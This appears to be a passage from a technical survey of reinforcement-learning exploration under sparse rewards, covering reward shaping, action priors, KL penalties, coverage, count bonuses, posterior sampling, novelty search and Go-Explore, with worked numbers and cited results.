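One objection to shaping is that it assumes the designer has already solved the problem. The designer must know that the lever matters before rewarding the learner for pulling it. Ng and colleagues suggested using the best possible value of each state as its potential, but anyone who knew those values could already work out the best policy. The shortest-path potential in the lava task also relies on prior knowledge, since the researchers calculated it from a complete map that the learner never saw.

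The objection is right about discovery, but a designer can know that a step is necessary without knowing how to carry it out. Few people could write down the steering movements that keep a bicycle upright, though anyone can say that it has to stay upright. A reward for an intermediate goal leaves the learner to find those movements. Klassen describes one of the original experiments, in which the learner had to collect numbered flags in a grid before going to the goal. The potential rose by the same amount with each flag, so the designers had to know the order of the flags but not the route.

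Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and make tools, has a longer chain. To mine a diamond, a player needs an iron pickaxe, which requires smelted iron, which requires a stone pickaxe, which requires a wooden one. Researchers often give the learner a milestone reward the first time it obtains each item in an episode. Giving each reward only once prevents the learner from making the same item repeatedly to collect more reward. But the designers take the list of milestones from the game's recipes, so the prerequisites are no longer hidden from them.

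Rewarding many plausible skills can work even if the designer does not know which of them the result depends on. In the Avida experiments, for example, no single reward for a simpler function was essential. This approach is less likely to help with a single arbitrary step, such as the lever, unless that step happens to be among those rewarded.

### Potentials learned from data

Records of earlier behaviour can replace the designer's knowledge, but they can also mislead. Li, Zhang and Bareinboim give the example of a robot that has to cross a hallway and does better if it first becomes stable. The true values are 5.0 for the unstable state and 5.5 for the stable one, so a potential based on them would reward the robot for becoming stable.

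Standard methods estimate the wrong values when the demonstrators could sense something that the record leaves out, in this case the step size needed to stay balanced. From a competent demonstrator's record, they give both the unstable and stable states a value of 10, so becoming stable earns nothing. From an incompetent demonstrator's record, they give the unstable state −23 and the stable one −42, so shaping with these values would penalise the robot by 19 for taking the preparatory step.

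Li and colleagues avoid this by calculating an upper limit on each state's value. To evaluate an action, they assume that whenever the demonstrator chose a different one, this action would have led to the best possible reward and next state. If they have several records, they use the lowest limit for each state. This approach makes the potential much less likely to steer the learner away from a useful step. But a record in which nobody ever pulled the lever contains no evidence that pulling it helps, and the method can only leave that possibility open.

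### Rewards written by language models

A language model may know from its training that levers tend to open things, so it could supply the missing knowledge by writing the reward function. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) studies such rewards in tasks where the original reward is sparse. These rewards do not have to be potential-based and may include penalties for lack of progress, so the theorem does not guarantee that the best policy stays the same. According to the paper, one-time milestone bonuses are safer than bonuses at every step, because bonuses at every step can teach the learner to put off finishing, but even one-time bonuses can change which behaviour is best.

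Other systems use a model to judge progress during training. *Reward-Zero* (Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues, 2026) starts from a sentence such as "The cabinet drawer is fully open". A network trained on images and text measures how closely the current camera image matches the sentence, and the system subtracts a penalty for similarity to the starting image. In a test with images from successive stages of robot tasks, the score moved in the right direction 72% of the time. Zhang and colleagues report that adding this score to hand-written rewards made PPO learn faster and succeed more often.

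The method also adds a bonus at every step when the match is close. With the default settings, a score of 0.9 earns about 0.44 per step, so a robot might gain by staying close to the goal without finishing. The score also may not reward a hidden prerequisite such as pulling a lever, since that may not make the room look more like a picture of an open chest.

In mathematics, a proof checker such as the programming language Lean can judge individual steps without knowing the solution. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) uses potential-based shaping as a model for rewards based on these checks. In the ideal version, the potential rises as long as the proof contains no errors and collapses at the first mistake. The paper does not claim the shaping theorem's guarantee, because the ideal potential depends on the true value of each partial proof, which nobody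 knows. The checker can confirm that a step is valid, but not whether it helps complete the proof.

### Step rewards from the learner's own attempts

A learner can also try to calculate step rewards without outside help. After each step, it runs several new attempts from that point and uses the share that succeed as an estimate of the state's value. The reward for a step is then the change in this estimate:

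step reward = V̂(s') − V̂(s)

If no attempt succeeds, both estimates are zero and so is the reward, because the calculation only divides up the credit for success.

Starting new attempts partway through helps if success from there is reasonably likely. With p = q = 0.01, an attempt that starts after a pull succeeds once in 100, compared with once in 10,000 from the beginning. Even so, a batch of eight such attempts contains no success 92% of the time. With ten locks still to open, each with a probability of 0.2, there is about a 90% chance that a million attempts would all fail.

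The problem remains if a trained predictor replaces the attempts. If every return so far has been zero, a network that fits them perfectly predicts zero everywhere, and a potential based on its predictions adds no reward. *Reward prediction for representation learning and reward shaping* uses a reward predictor as the potential and gradually reduces the shaping to limit the harm from prediction errors. Once the learner has found a reward, this can spread information about it to earlier states. Khabibullaev and Dandekar also cite a 2025 study in which shaping with the learner's own value estimates helped in some environments and slowed learning in others.

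To get started, such a learner needs another incentive to explore. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) therefore combines rewards that the learner designs for itself with exploration bonuses.

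## What the learner tries before it has learned

A learner can also reach a hidden prerequisite sooner, without any extra reward, if it starts likely to take the right actions. Its action prior is the probability it gives an action before training on the task. In the lever task, the starting values of p and q are priors. A learner with no information about its task usually starts with a uniform prior, which gives every action the same probability. Other priors come from the designer, earlier training or records of human behaviour.

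### One neglected step

Suppose a task requires n steps in order, and the learner takes each one with probability p₁, p₂, …, pₙ once it has taken the steps before it. As long as its policy does not change, the average number of attempts up to the first success is

1/(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)

With four steps and ten possible actions at each, the prior makes a large difference:

| Prior on the four correct actions | Chance of success per attempt |
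|---|---|
| 0.1 on each (uniform) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.5 on each | 1 in 16 |
| 0.5 on three, 0.1 on the fourth | 1 in 80 |
| 0.5 on three, 0.001 on the fourth | 1 in 8,000 |

If the learner rarely tries one of the prerequisites, most of the help is lost. Even if it took the other three steps every time, it would still need 1,000 attempts on average. The four probabilities in the last row average 0.375, so a designer who looked only at averages would miss the problem.

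Each factor in the product is the probability that the learner takes a step unprompted at the right point, which can differ greatly from its skill at that step. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) tested this with three small language models and two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit. Each problem required two to four operations, including at least one of each, and only a fully correct solution earned a reward.

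Models that had learned only the first operation never solved a test problem, before or after reinforcement learning. Models that had learned each operation separately could perform either one almost perfectly on request, but they also solved no test problems before reinforcement learning. Afterward, two of these three models still solved none, and the third, Gemma-3-1B, solved 48%. According to its logs, Gemma-3-1B could solve 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts before reinforcement learning, so it had a few successes to learn from.

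Separate tests of each skill can also underestimate what reinforcement learning can achieve. After 300 examples of mixed sequences, the models that had started with only the first operation still failed almost every separate test of the second. But they now solved whole problems in 0.1% to 0.5% of attempts, and reinforcement learning raised this to between 17% and 40%.

### Priors compared with shaping

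A prior changes which actions the learner tries, while shaping changes which actions it learns to repeat. If p = q = 0.01, raising the prior probability of pulling the lever to 0.5 cuts the average wait for the first reward from 10,000 episodes to 200, about the same wait as with the bonus for pulling. The prior doesn't change the reward, so unlike the bonus, it cannot change which policy is best or create a loop for the learner to exploit.

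However, the learner can unlearn a prior before it helps. In the room with the dish, suppose again that b = 0.3 and q starts at 0.02. If p starts at 0.5 instead of 0.1, exact gradient ascent still lowers it to about 1 in 100,000 before q reaches 0.3. If p starts at 0.9, it falls only to about 0.18, and q passes 0.3 after roughly a hundred updates. Starting q above 0.3 would avoid this initial decline in p.

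Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, varied both the prior and the reward. They first rewarded models only for producing one exact film quotation:

| Model | Probability before training | Probability after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% |

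These models differ in more than their priors, but changing the prior within each model had the same effect. All four models ended above 92% when supervised training had first raised the starting probability to between 8% and 43%, and all four stayed at zero when it had lowered the probability to zero.

Rewarding partial matches brought Qwen3-1.7B to nearly 50%. Another model solved a competition mathematics problem 4% of the time. Rewarding the answer raised this only to 10%, but partial credit for five intermediate results raised it to 92%. A starting probability of about 4% was therefore enough for the quotation but not for the mathematics problem, so no single threshold applies to every task.

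Clay and colleagues conclude that rewards for partial progress can teach behaviour that the original model almost never produces. In the cases they tested, the starting probability of that behaviour was about 0.5% or 4%. When they first trained a version of the model to avoid the correct answer, it learned to earn partial credit but never solved the problem.

### A penalty for leaving the prior

The penalty that keeps a language model close to its starting policy, π_ref, is usually β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the responses the model now gives. The policy that maximises the reward minus this penalty is

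π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(R(y)/β)

where R(y) is the reward for response y. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives this by setting the derivative of the penalised reward to zero for each response. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the formula multiplies the odds of success by exp(1/β). For the four-step task, the best policy under the penalty then succeeds this often:

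| Success under the prior | β = 0.1 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 16 | 99.9% | 91% | 33% |
| 1 in 8,000 | 73% | 1.8% | 0.09% |

A policy that performs the correct sequence every time incurs a penalty of β × ln 8,000, or about 9.0β, when the prior gives one necessary step a low probability. That step contributes 6.9β of the penalty. At β = 0.2, the penalty is 1.8, more than the reward of 1, so the best policy usually fails. If the prior probability of a necessary step is exactly zero, the best policy never takes that step, however small β is.

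The formula describes the best policy, but the learner still has to find its first success. *Preference-grounded Token-level Guidance for Language Model Fine-tuning* (2023) points out that when a method estimates action values with a sparse reward, its estimates early in a text mainly reflect future penalties.

Training for success in at least one of k attempts weakens the penalty on hard problems. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, proved that this is equivalent to replacing β with

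β / (k(1 − p*)ᵏ⁻¹)

where p* is the best policy's chance of success in one attempt. With β = 0.2 and k = 4, the success rate for the prior that neglects a step rises from 1.8% to about 26%. For the good prior it falls from 91% to about 49%, because a second success in the same group of four earns nothing extra.

A small experiment shows how the penalty can affect a single decisive step. In *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025) taught a language model to add numbers of up to seven digits, then used reinforcement learning to extend it to eight. The model tended to treat the longer numbers as shorter ones, and almost all its mistakes came from a few tokens where it had to depart from what it had learned. With the ordinary KL penalty, the probability of the right choice at those tokens often fell back to its old level.

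Performance improved considerably when Vassoyan and colleagues reduced the penalty wherever the original model had been uncertain. This works only if the original model is uncertain about the missing step. If it confidently favours the wrong action, as when it gives the right one a probability of 0.001, the penalty stays close to full strength. The researchers acknowledge that their method does not deal with overconfidence.

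### What coverage can and cannot save

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, measure the quality of a starting policy with the coverage coefficient:

C_cov = the largest value of π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)

over all prompts x and responses y, where π* is again the best policy under the penalty. A high coefficient means poor coverage. If the best policy always performs the one correct sequence in the four-step task, the coefficient is 16 with the good prior and 8,000 with the prior that neglects a step. The penalty keeps the coefficient at or below exp(R_max/β), where R_max is the largest possible reward.

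The paper counts the responses that need grading, which it calls data, separately from the responses the model has to generate, which it uses as a measure of computation. Passive exploration generates responses from the current policy without seeking out informative ones. In the worst case, the standard passive method needs at least about min(C_cov, exp(R_max/β)) graded responses. Active exploration seeks out informative responses and can succeed with about d²/ε² graded responses regardless of coverage, where d is the number of features that describe a response and ε is the acceptable shortfall from the best policy.

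Active exploration saves data under the assumption that rewards are linear in the features, because grading one response then provides information about others. A combination lock has no such shared structure, so with four steps and ten actions per step, each of the 10,000 sequences would need its own feature and the saving would disappear.

Even with shared features, poor coverage increases the computation needed. Foster and colleagues proved that an algorithm must either grade at least an eighth of all possible responses or generate roughly min(C_cov, exp(R_max/β)) of them. The exact theorem has a smaller constant in the exponent and requires enough features. The proof uses a problem where one good response is hidden among many useless ones. The learner can search through settings of the model's parameters, which takes time exponential in d, or sample from the starting policy until the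 good response appears.

Their algorithm, SpannerSampling, comes close to this limit by generating many responses and grading few. It works in two phases:

1. It draws pairs of responses from the starting policy and has a pair graded only if the difference between their features is sufficiently unlike the differences it has already collected.
2. It fits a model of the reward to these grades. It then draws more responses from the starting policy, keeps those with high predicted rewards more often, has them graded and refits the model. It ignores predictions for responses unlike anything in the first collection.

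The number of graded responses does not depend on coverage, but the number of generated responses grows in proportion to C_cov. The extra generation continues after training, because the final policy still produces each answer by filtering drafts from the starting policy. For the neglected step, each answer could require thousands of drafts.

Coverage can be much better for individual steps than for whole sequences. The per-step coefficient is the largest ratio between the two policies' probabilities for any single action. In the four-step task, assuming that the best policy always succeeds, the two coefficients are:

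| Prior | Whole sequence | Single step |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 10,000 | 10 |
| 0.5 on each step | 16 | 2 |
| 0.5 on three, 0.001 on the fourth | 8,000 | 1,000 |

A second algorithm by Foster and colleagues, which they describe as a proof of concept, depends on the per-step coefficient. It learns the last step first and works backwards, so it must be able to restart from partly completed sequences. It also requires the best policy to have a simple mathematical form at every step. Its advantage is greatest when every step is moderately unlikely, and much smaller when one neglected step causes most of the difficulty.

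Checking every step gives a similar improvement. In *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) studied a simplified language model in which each question has one correct answer. Their method needs a number of graded answers proportional to 1/α, where α is the starting probability of the correct answer. This number can grow exponentially with the answer's length when the model is hardly more likely than random guessing to produce it. If a grader checks the answer after every token, the number grows linearly with length instead. In the four-step task, a learner that could confirm each step and retry it from the same point would need 40 tries on average with a uniform prior, and 1,006 with a prior that neglects one step.

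### A prior that guides search

AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind that plays chess, shogi and Go, uses a prior to decide which moves to examine. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, trained it without any human games. A neural network gives each legal move a prior and estimates the value of the position. Before moving, the program simulates many possible continuations. At each position in a simulation, it chooses the move with the highest score:

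score(a) = Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + n(a))

Q(a) is the average value the search has found after move a, P(a) is the move's prior, n(a) is the number of times the search has tried it, and N is the total for all moves. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), which reuses AlphaZero's constants for board games, sets c = 1.25 + ln((N + 19,653)/19,652). After 100 visits to a position, c is about 1.255. With three legal moves, the scores might then be:

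| Move | Q | Prior | Visits | Second term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.60 | 80 | 0.09 | 0.59 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.39 | 20 | 0.23 | 0.63 |
| C | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

The search chooses B, although A has the higher average value, because it has tried B less often. Suppose C is the preparatory move. With a prior of 0.1, C's score would be 1.26 and the search would try it next. With a prior of 0.01, and if the best rival score stayed near 0.6, the search would not try C until about 2,000 visits, but AlphaZero ran only 800 simulations per move.

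The network learns its priors by matching how often the search visited each move, so a rarely visited move tends to stay that way. To counter this, Silver and colleagues added random noise to the prior. If noise made up a quarter of the prior and were spread evenly over the three moves, C's prior would rise to 0.09 and its score to 1.14, so the search would try it at once.

AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, won 28 and drew 72 of 100 games against Stockfish, then a world-champion chess program. It examined 80,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. A useful prior therefore doesn't have to come from people. But every game AlphaZero played against itself ended in a result it could learn from, whereas a learner in front of a locked chest may see only failures.

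### Priors learned from people

Human behaviour is a natural source of priors for tasks in which random play almost never succeeds. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached the highest league of the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019, first learned to imitate recorded human games. The reinforcement learning that followed penalised it for departing from the imitated policy and sometimes rewarded it for following human strategies. A version trained without human data played far worse.

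OpenAI's Video PreTraining project applied the idea to Minecraft in 2022. The researchers trained a network to infer a player's key presses and mouse movements from video, used it to label about 70,000 hours of online videos, and trained a policy to imitate them. They then used reinforcement learning with a reward for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. Starting from the imitated behaviour, the learner made the pickaxe in 2.5% of ten-minute episodes. A learner that started from random behaviour never learned to collect wood reliably, even though it could earn the same rewards.

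In the same project, progress stalled without the KL penalty, probably because the learner forgot skills that it would need later but had not yet had a chance to use. So although a KL penalty can hold back a step that is unlikely under the prior, it can also preserve a preparatory step until the learner is good enough to benefit from it.

Later experiments with language models show that even a few examples can supply a missing sequence. In Qu's study, the models that already knew both operations started with a success rate of zero. A hundred examples of mixed operations raised it to between 5% and 55%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to between 31% and 98%.

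### Priors over whole sequences

A learner can also choose whole sequences of actions at once by using options. An option consists of a set of states in which the learner may start it, a policy to follow and a rule for when to stop. The simplest kind repeats one action. Suppose a corridor requires ten steps to the right. A learner that chooses left or right at random before every step succeeds in one attempt out of 1,024 on average, but one that keeps its first choice for ten steps succeeds half the time. Repeating one action would not open a lock that requires alternating actions.

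Options help only if they contain useful sequences. In the four-step task, adding an option that performs the first three steps gives the learner eleven choices. The probability of choosing that option and then the fourth action is 1/11² = 1/121, and the learner occasionally succeeds by other routes. Adding eight useless options instead lowers the probability of each correct action from 1/10 to 1/18, so the chance of success falls to about 1 in 105,000.

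In *Discovering Options for Exploration by Minimizing Cover Time*, Jinnai, Park and colleagues (2019) chose options without using any information about the reward. Their method takes a map of the states, finds the two that are farthest apart by a measure of how well the map is connected, adds options leading from each to the other, and repeats. In a maze with four rooms, eight options reduced the average number of steps a random walk needed to visit every state from 1,094.8 to 672.0.

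The analysis counts each option as a single step, so the saving in individual moves may be smaller than the analysis shows. The method also needs a map and assumes that the learner can reverse every move. In the lever example, the map would have to include the room with the latch up as a separate state. Otherwise, the options would lead only to different places in the room.

### When the prior is wrong

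A prior can make a step unlikely to be tried because the behaviour it was learned from never required that step. Videos of people opening unlocked chests contain no examples of pulling a lever first, and imitating more of them would make the learner even less likely to try it.

Training can also strengthen a bad prior when the reward contains no useful information. Clay and colleagues gave models random rewards on 100 mathematics prompts. The Qwen model became more accurate, but an OLMo model's score on a test of school mathematics fell from 86% to about 32%. The researchers suggest that both models mainly became more confident in what they already tended to do, which helped only if it was correct. Higher accuracy after training is therefore weak evidence that the model learned a new step from the reward.

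One protection is to mix the prior with some uniform exploration. If the learner chooses uniformly among the ten actions 10% of the time and follows its prior otherwise, its chances in the four-step task change as follows:

| Prior | Prior alone | With 10% uniform choices |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 on each step | 1 in 16 | 1 in 22 |
| 0.5 on three, 0.001 on the fourth | 1 in 8,000 | about 1 in 940 |

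## Searching by novelty and uncertainty

Random exploration ignores what the learner has already learned. A learner can instead record what it has tried and favour the actions and states it has the least information about. It may then find a hidden prerequisite without first identifying the missing step, because that step leads to a new state.

### Optimism

*R-max* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) describes an algorithm that assumes the best about everything it has not tested. The learner models the environment as a table of the reward and next state for every action in every state. At the start, every entry gives the highest possible reward, R_max, and leads to an imaginary state where all actions earn R_max forever. The learner works out the best plan under this model and follows it. Once it has tried an action in a state often enough, it replaces that entry with what it observed and plans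 again.

Because the plan covers many steps, the learner will cross any number of familiar states to reach an untested action. Random guessing takes exponentially many attempts to open the combination lock, but this learner solves it one step at a time, repeating the steps it has solved and testing a new action at the next one. If the lock is deterministic, one test of each action is enough. A ten-step lock with four actions per step has 40 actions to test, plus four in the dead end. Every episode tests at least one of them, so the learner opens the lock within 44 episodes, compared with about a million for random guessing. A twenty-step lock takes at most 84 episodes instead of about a trillion.

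Brafman and Tennenholtz proved that, with high probability, R-max comes close to the best achievable average reward in a number of steps that is polynomial in the number of states, the number of actions and the time a good policy needs for its average reward to settle. The constants are very large. To allow for chance, the learner treats an action as tested only after more than

(4NT × R_max/ε)³

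visits, where N is the number of states, T is the settling time and ε is the permitted error. With N = 3, T = 2, R_max = 1 and ε = 0.1, that is about 14 million visits to each action. The theorem rules out exponential growth, but its formula is no guide to how many episodes a real task needs.

In the lever task with a visible latch, the three states are the start, the chest with the latch up and the chest with the latch down. The learner pulls the lever within the first two episodes because it has not tried it. The pull leads to a new state with two more untested actions, so the state is worth visiting again whatever reward the pull gives. If one test of each action is enough, the learner finds the reward within four episodes, compared with an average of 10,000 for a learner that samples from a policy with p = q = 0.01. The dish's prize of 0.3 doesn't raise this limit, because the learner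 assumes an untested action will yield 1.

A count bonus is a milder form of optimism. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, give the formula of an earlier method by Strehl and Littman:

V(s) = max over a of [R̂(s, a) + γ × expected V(s′) + β/√N(s, a)]

R̂ is the average reward observed so far, N(s, a) is the number of times the learner has taken action a in state s, and β sets the size of the bonus. If the learner has pulled the lever 4 times in 1,000 episodes, the bonus is 0.5β for pulling it and 0.03β for leaving it alone. The bonuses for rarely tried actions at the chest also raise the value of pulling the lever, because V(s′) includes them.

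Unlike a fixed bonus for pulling the lever, a count bonus shrinks as the learner collects it, so repeating the same loop earns less each time. But it must not shrink too fast. Bellemare and colleagues cite a proof by Kolter and Ng that no method whose bonus is at most β/N can guarantee near-optimal behaviour.

### Posterior sampling

Posterior sampling explores without assuming the best about the environment. The learner starts with a prior over possible environments and updates it after each episode to a posterior, the probability of each environment given everything observed so far. It then draws one environment at random from the posterior and follows the best policy for that environment during the next episode. *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling* (Osband, Van Roy and Russo, 2013) proved one of the first regret bounds for a method that does not rely on optimism.

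Suppose the learner assigns a 10% probability to environments in which the lever releases the chest, and expects no reward in the others. In one episode out of ten, it draws an environment of the first kind and pulls the lever and opens the chest as a single plan, so it needs ten episodes on average to find the reward. A learner that chose each of the two steps separately with 10% probability would need 100.

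In *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*, Goo and Hong (2026) proved that the expected total shortfall of posterior sampling over K episodes of H steps grows at most like √(SAH³K), where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. This ignores logarithmic factors and a term that hardly grows with K. No method can achieve a better rate in the worst case. Earlier proofs of comparable bounds restricted the prior, but this one allows any prior, including one in which testing one lever changes what the learner believes about the others.

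The shortfall is an average over environments drawn from the prior, so the result gives no guarantee for a learner whose prior rules out the lever. The result also assumes that the learner can calculate the posterior exactly, which may be difficult.

### Bonuses for large environments

Counts are of little use when the learner hardly ever sees the same state twice, as with the screens of a video game. Bellemare and colleagues therefore replaced them with pseudo-counts. They trained a density model, which gives each screen a probability based on the screens seen so far. If ρ is the probability of a screen before the model trains on it once more and ρ′ is the probability afterwards, the pseudo-count is

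N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ)

The pseudo-count is about 1 if the probability rises from 0.0100 to 0.0198, and about 99 if it rises only to 0.0101. A screen that resembles many earlier ones gets a high pseudo-count even if the learner has never seen that exact screen. The bonus in the experiments was 0.05/√(N̂ + 0.01), which falls from 0.5 for a completely new screen to 0.05 at a pseudo-count of 1 and 0.005 at 99.

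The best-known test of such methods is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player avoids traps, collects keys and opens doors. The player must fetch a key before a door will open, but the game also gives points for the key, so fetching it is not a preparatory action in the strict sense. The harder part is the long series of exact moves needed to earn the first points. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) report in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* that random play reaches the first key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the first room once every few million. With pseudo-counts, a version of DQN learned to move through 15 of the first level's 24 rooms within 50 million frames, and one run consistently scored 6,600 points.

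Burda and colleagues used two neural networks instead of a density model. The first has random weights that never change, and it turns each screen into a list of numbers. The second trains on the screens the learner visits and predicts those numbers. Its error is larger for unfamiliar screens than for familiar ones, so the error can serve as the bonus. With this bonus, PPO averaged 8,152 points, compared with 2,497 without it and 4,753 for an average human player.

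The researchers also trained learners on the bonus alone. These learners consistently found more than half of the rooms, and one run found 21. Their scores also rose, although they were not rewarded for scoring. Burda and colleagues explain that the learner needs objects such as keys to reach new rooms. This is good evidence that novelty can lead a learner to a prerequisite it has no other reason to fulfil.

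But the bonus did not teach the learner to save keys. The first level has four keys and six doors, each key opens one door, and the last room lies behind two doors. To finish the level, the player must leave two easier doors closed, although opening them would earn points immediately. The bonus for saving keys was too small to outweigh those points, so the learner saved them only rarely, by accident. Burda and colleagues conclude that their method handles the consequences of short-term decisions but not long-term plans.

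### Novelty search

Novelty search ignores the task's reward. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, evolved neural networks to steer simulated robots through a maze. They scored each robot by the average distance from its finishing point to the nearest finishing points of other robots, in the current population and in an archive of earlier ones. Robots that finished in unusual places had the most offspring.

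For comparison, they ran the same evolutionary algorithm with a score for finishing close to the goal, and again with random scores. The mazes had dead ends near the goal, which made closeness a deceptive reward. The table shows how many runs found a robot that could reach the goal.

| Maze | Novelty | Closeness to the goal | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
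| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | not run |

A later passage in the paper gives four successes instead of three for the closeness score in the hard maze, which doesn't change the comparison. In the medium maze, novelty search needed about 18,000 evaluations on average and the closeness score about 56,000. In the hard maze, a robot has to move away from the goal before reaching it. Robots that do this get a lower closeness score, but novelty search keeps them as long as they finish somewhere new.

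The last row shows how much the walls contributed. Without them, robots could wander into the empty space outside, where almost any direction led to a new finishing point. Novelty search then did little to favour robots that could get through the maze.

### Go-Explore

Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019), in *Go-Explore*, suggested that novelty bonuses often fail for two reasons. They called the first reason "detachment". Suppose a learner starts between two mazes, explores half of the western one and then, by chance, moves to the eastern one. By the time it finishes there, it may have forgotten the way through the western maze. It has also used up the bonuses along that path, so they no longer lead it back to the unexplored half.

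The second problem, derailment, occurs when the learner tries to return to a promising state but its own random actions throw it off course. If the way back takes 100 exact moves and the learner makes a wrong random move 5% of the time, it arrives in 0.6% of attempts. The DeepSea runs in which A2C reached the treasure but never learned to do so reliably may be a related failure.

Go-Explore separates returning from exploring. It keeps an archive of cells, which are groups of similar states, together with the best sequence of actions found so far for reaching each one. It then repeats these steps:

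1. It picks a cell from the archive, with a preference for promising ones, such as those it has rarely visited.
2. It returns to that cell without any random actions, usually by restoring a saved state of the simulator.
3. It explores from there with random actions.
4. It adds any new cells to the archive, along with any better routes to old ones.

The sequences it finds work only if the game unfolds in exactly the same way each time. A second phase therefore uses them as demonstrations to train a policy that can cope with random disturbances. In Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2021), in *First return, then explore*, the average scores on Montezuma's Revenge were far above those of earlier methods:

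| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| PPO without a bonus | 2,497 |
| Pseudo-counts | 3,700 |
| Random network distillation | 8,152 |
| Best earlier method in the 2021 comparison | 11,618 |
| Go-Explore without knowledge of the game | 43,791 |
| Go-Explore with knowledge of the game | 1,731,645 |

The human world record was 1.2 million. On Pitfall, another Atari game, Go-Explore without knowledge of the game scored 6,954, while earlier methods had never scored above zero under the same test conditions.

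A test with a simulated robot arm was closer to the lever example. The arm had to pick up an object and put it on one of four shelves, two of them behind latched doors, and earned a reward only when the object was on the right shelf. PPO found no reward in a billion frames. A learner with a count bonus based on the same cells as Go-Explore also found none, despite having 50 times as many frames as Go-Explore's exploration phase. Go-Explore found successful sequences for all four shelves, and the policies trained on them worked in 99% of trials. The comparison does not separate the benefit of remembering cells from that of restoring saved states. A physical robot cannot restore saved states, but the same paper describes a version that learns a policy for returning to cells instead.

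### Work since Go-Explore

High scores on Montezuma's Revenge made bonuses look more useful than they are in general. Whitney, Bloesch and colleagues (2021), in *Decoupled Exploration and Exploitation Policies for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, cite a 2020 study by Taiga and colleagues in which no bonus method did better than simple random actions across the whole Atari collection. Whitney and colleagues blame two weaknesses. As long as the bonus is above zero, the learner optimises the wrong reward. The bonus also changes faster than the policy, so the learner may go to the most novel state and stay there for the rest of the episode, even though the state stops being novel almost at once.

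Their remedy is to train one policy on the task's reward and another on the bonus, then choose actions that both policies favour. This resembles First-Explore's separation of exploring from exploiting, but here the two policies act together within the same episode. On tasks with frequent rewards, the method did no worse than ordinary training, while a standard bonus often made learning worse.

*Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments* (Cho and Tran, 2026) also keeps the bonus out of the main objective. The algorithm makes several copies of the current policy and trains each for a few updates on a different exploration reward. It then measures how much task reward each copy earns and works out how to change the original policy so that copies trained this way would earn more. The original policy may almost never succeed at the lever, but a copy trained to reach unfamiliar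 states might pull it and open the chest often enough to provide a usable gradient. Cho and Tran report that the algorithm outperforms the comparison methods in both discrete and continuous tasks. It can find only policies that lie within a few exploratory updates of some starting policy.

For language models, it is hard to decide what counts as new. Almost every long answer is a text the model has never written before, so counting whole texts would give all of them the same bonus. One option is to compare numerical features of the answers, as SpannerSampling does. Another is to count final answers, which repeat much more often.

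Group-relative training learns nothing from a group in which every answer is wrong, unless rare final answers earn a bonus. Suppose that seven of eight answers give 12, one gives 15, and the correct result is 20. With a small bonus for the rarer answer, the formula gives 15 an advantage of +2.65 and each 12 an advantage of −0.38. Because the formula divides by the group's standard deviation, these advantages don't depend on the size of the bonus, and they are the same as if 15 had been correct. The update therefore pushes the model away from its usual mistake as strongly as a correct answer would, but towards another wrong answer. This helps only if less common answers are more likely to include the missing step.

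### Noise and hidden changes

Novelty can also be endless and irrelevant. The standard example is the noisy television, a screen of random static that a learner can watch. If the bonus is the error in predicting the next observation, watching the static always earns a high bonus because it is unpredictable. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) put such a television in a maze and gave the learner an action to change the channel. Learning slowed drastically, though some learners eventually reached the goal consistently.

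The same thing can happen without a television. Burda and colleagues gave a learner a bonus for errors in predicting the next screen in Montezuma's Revenge, with the game set to repeat the previous action at random. The learner moved back and forth between two rooms because it could not predict whether its next step would take it across the boundary. It averaged 400 points, well below PPO without the bonus.

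Random network distillation avoids part of this problem. Its second network predicts numbers that depend only on the current screen, so there is always a right answer to learn. But every picture of static is a new screen. *Beyond Surprise* (2023) found that this method gave its highest bonuses for watching television in a maze where the learner could do so at any time. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) compared random network distillation with a learner trained to reach a given goal state. The learner with the bonus spent two to four times as long in the room with the television, but its success rate fell by only about 11%, compared with about 8% for the other learner.

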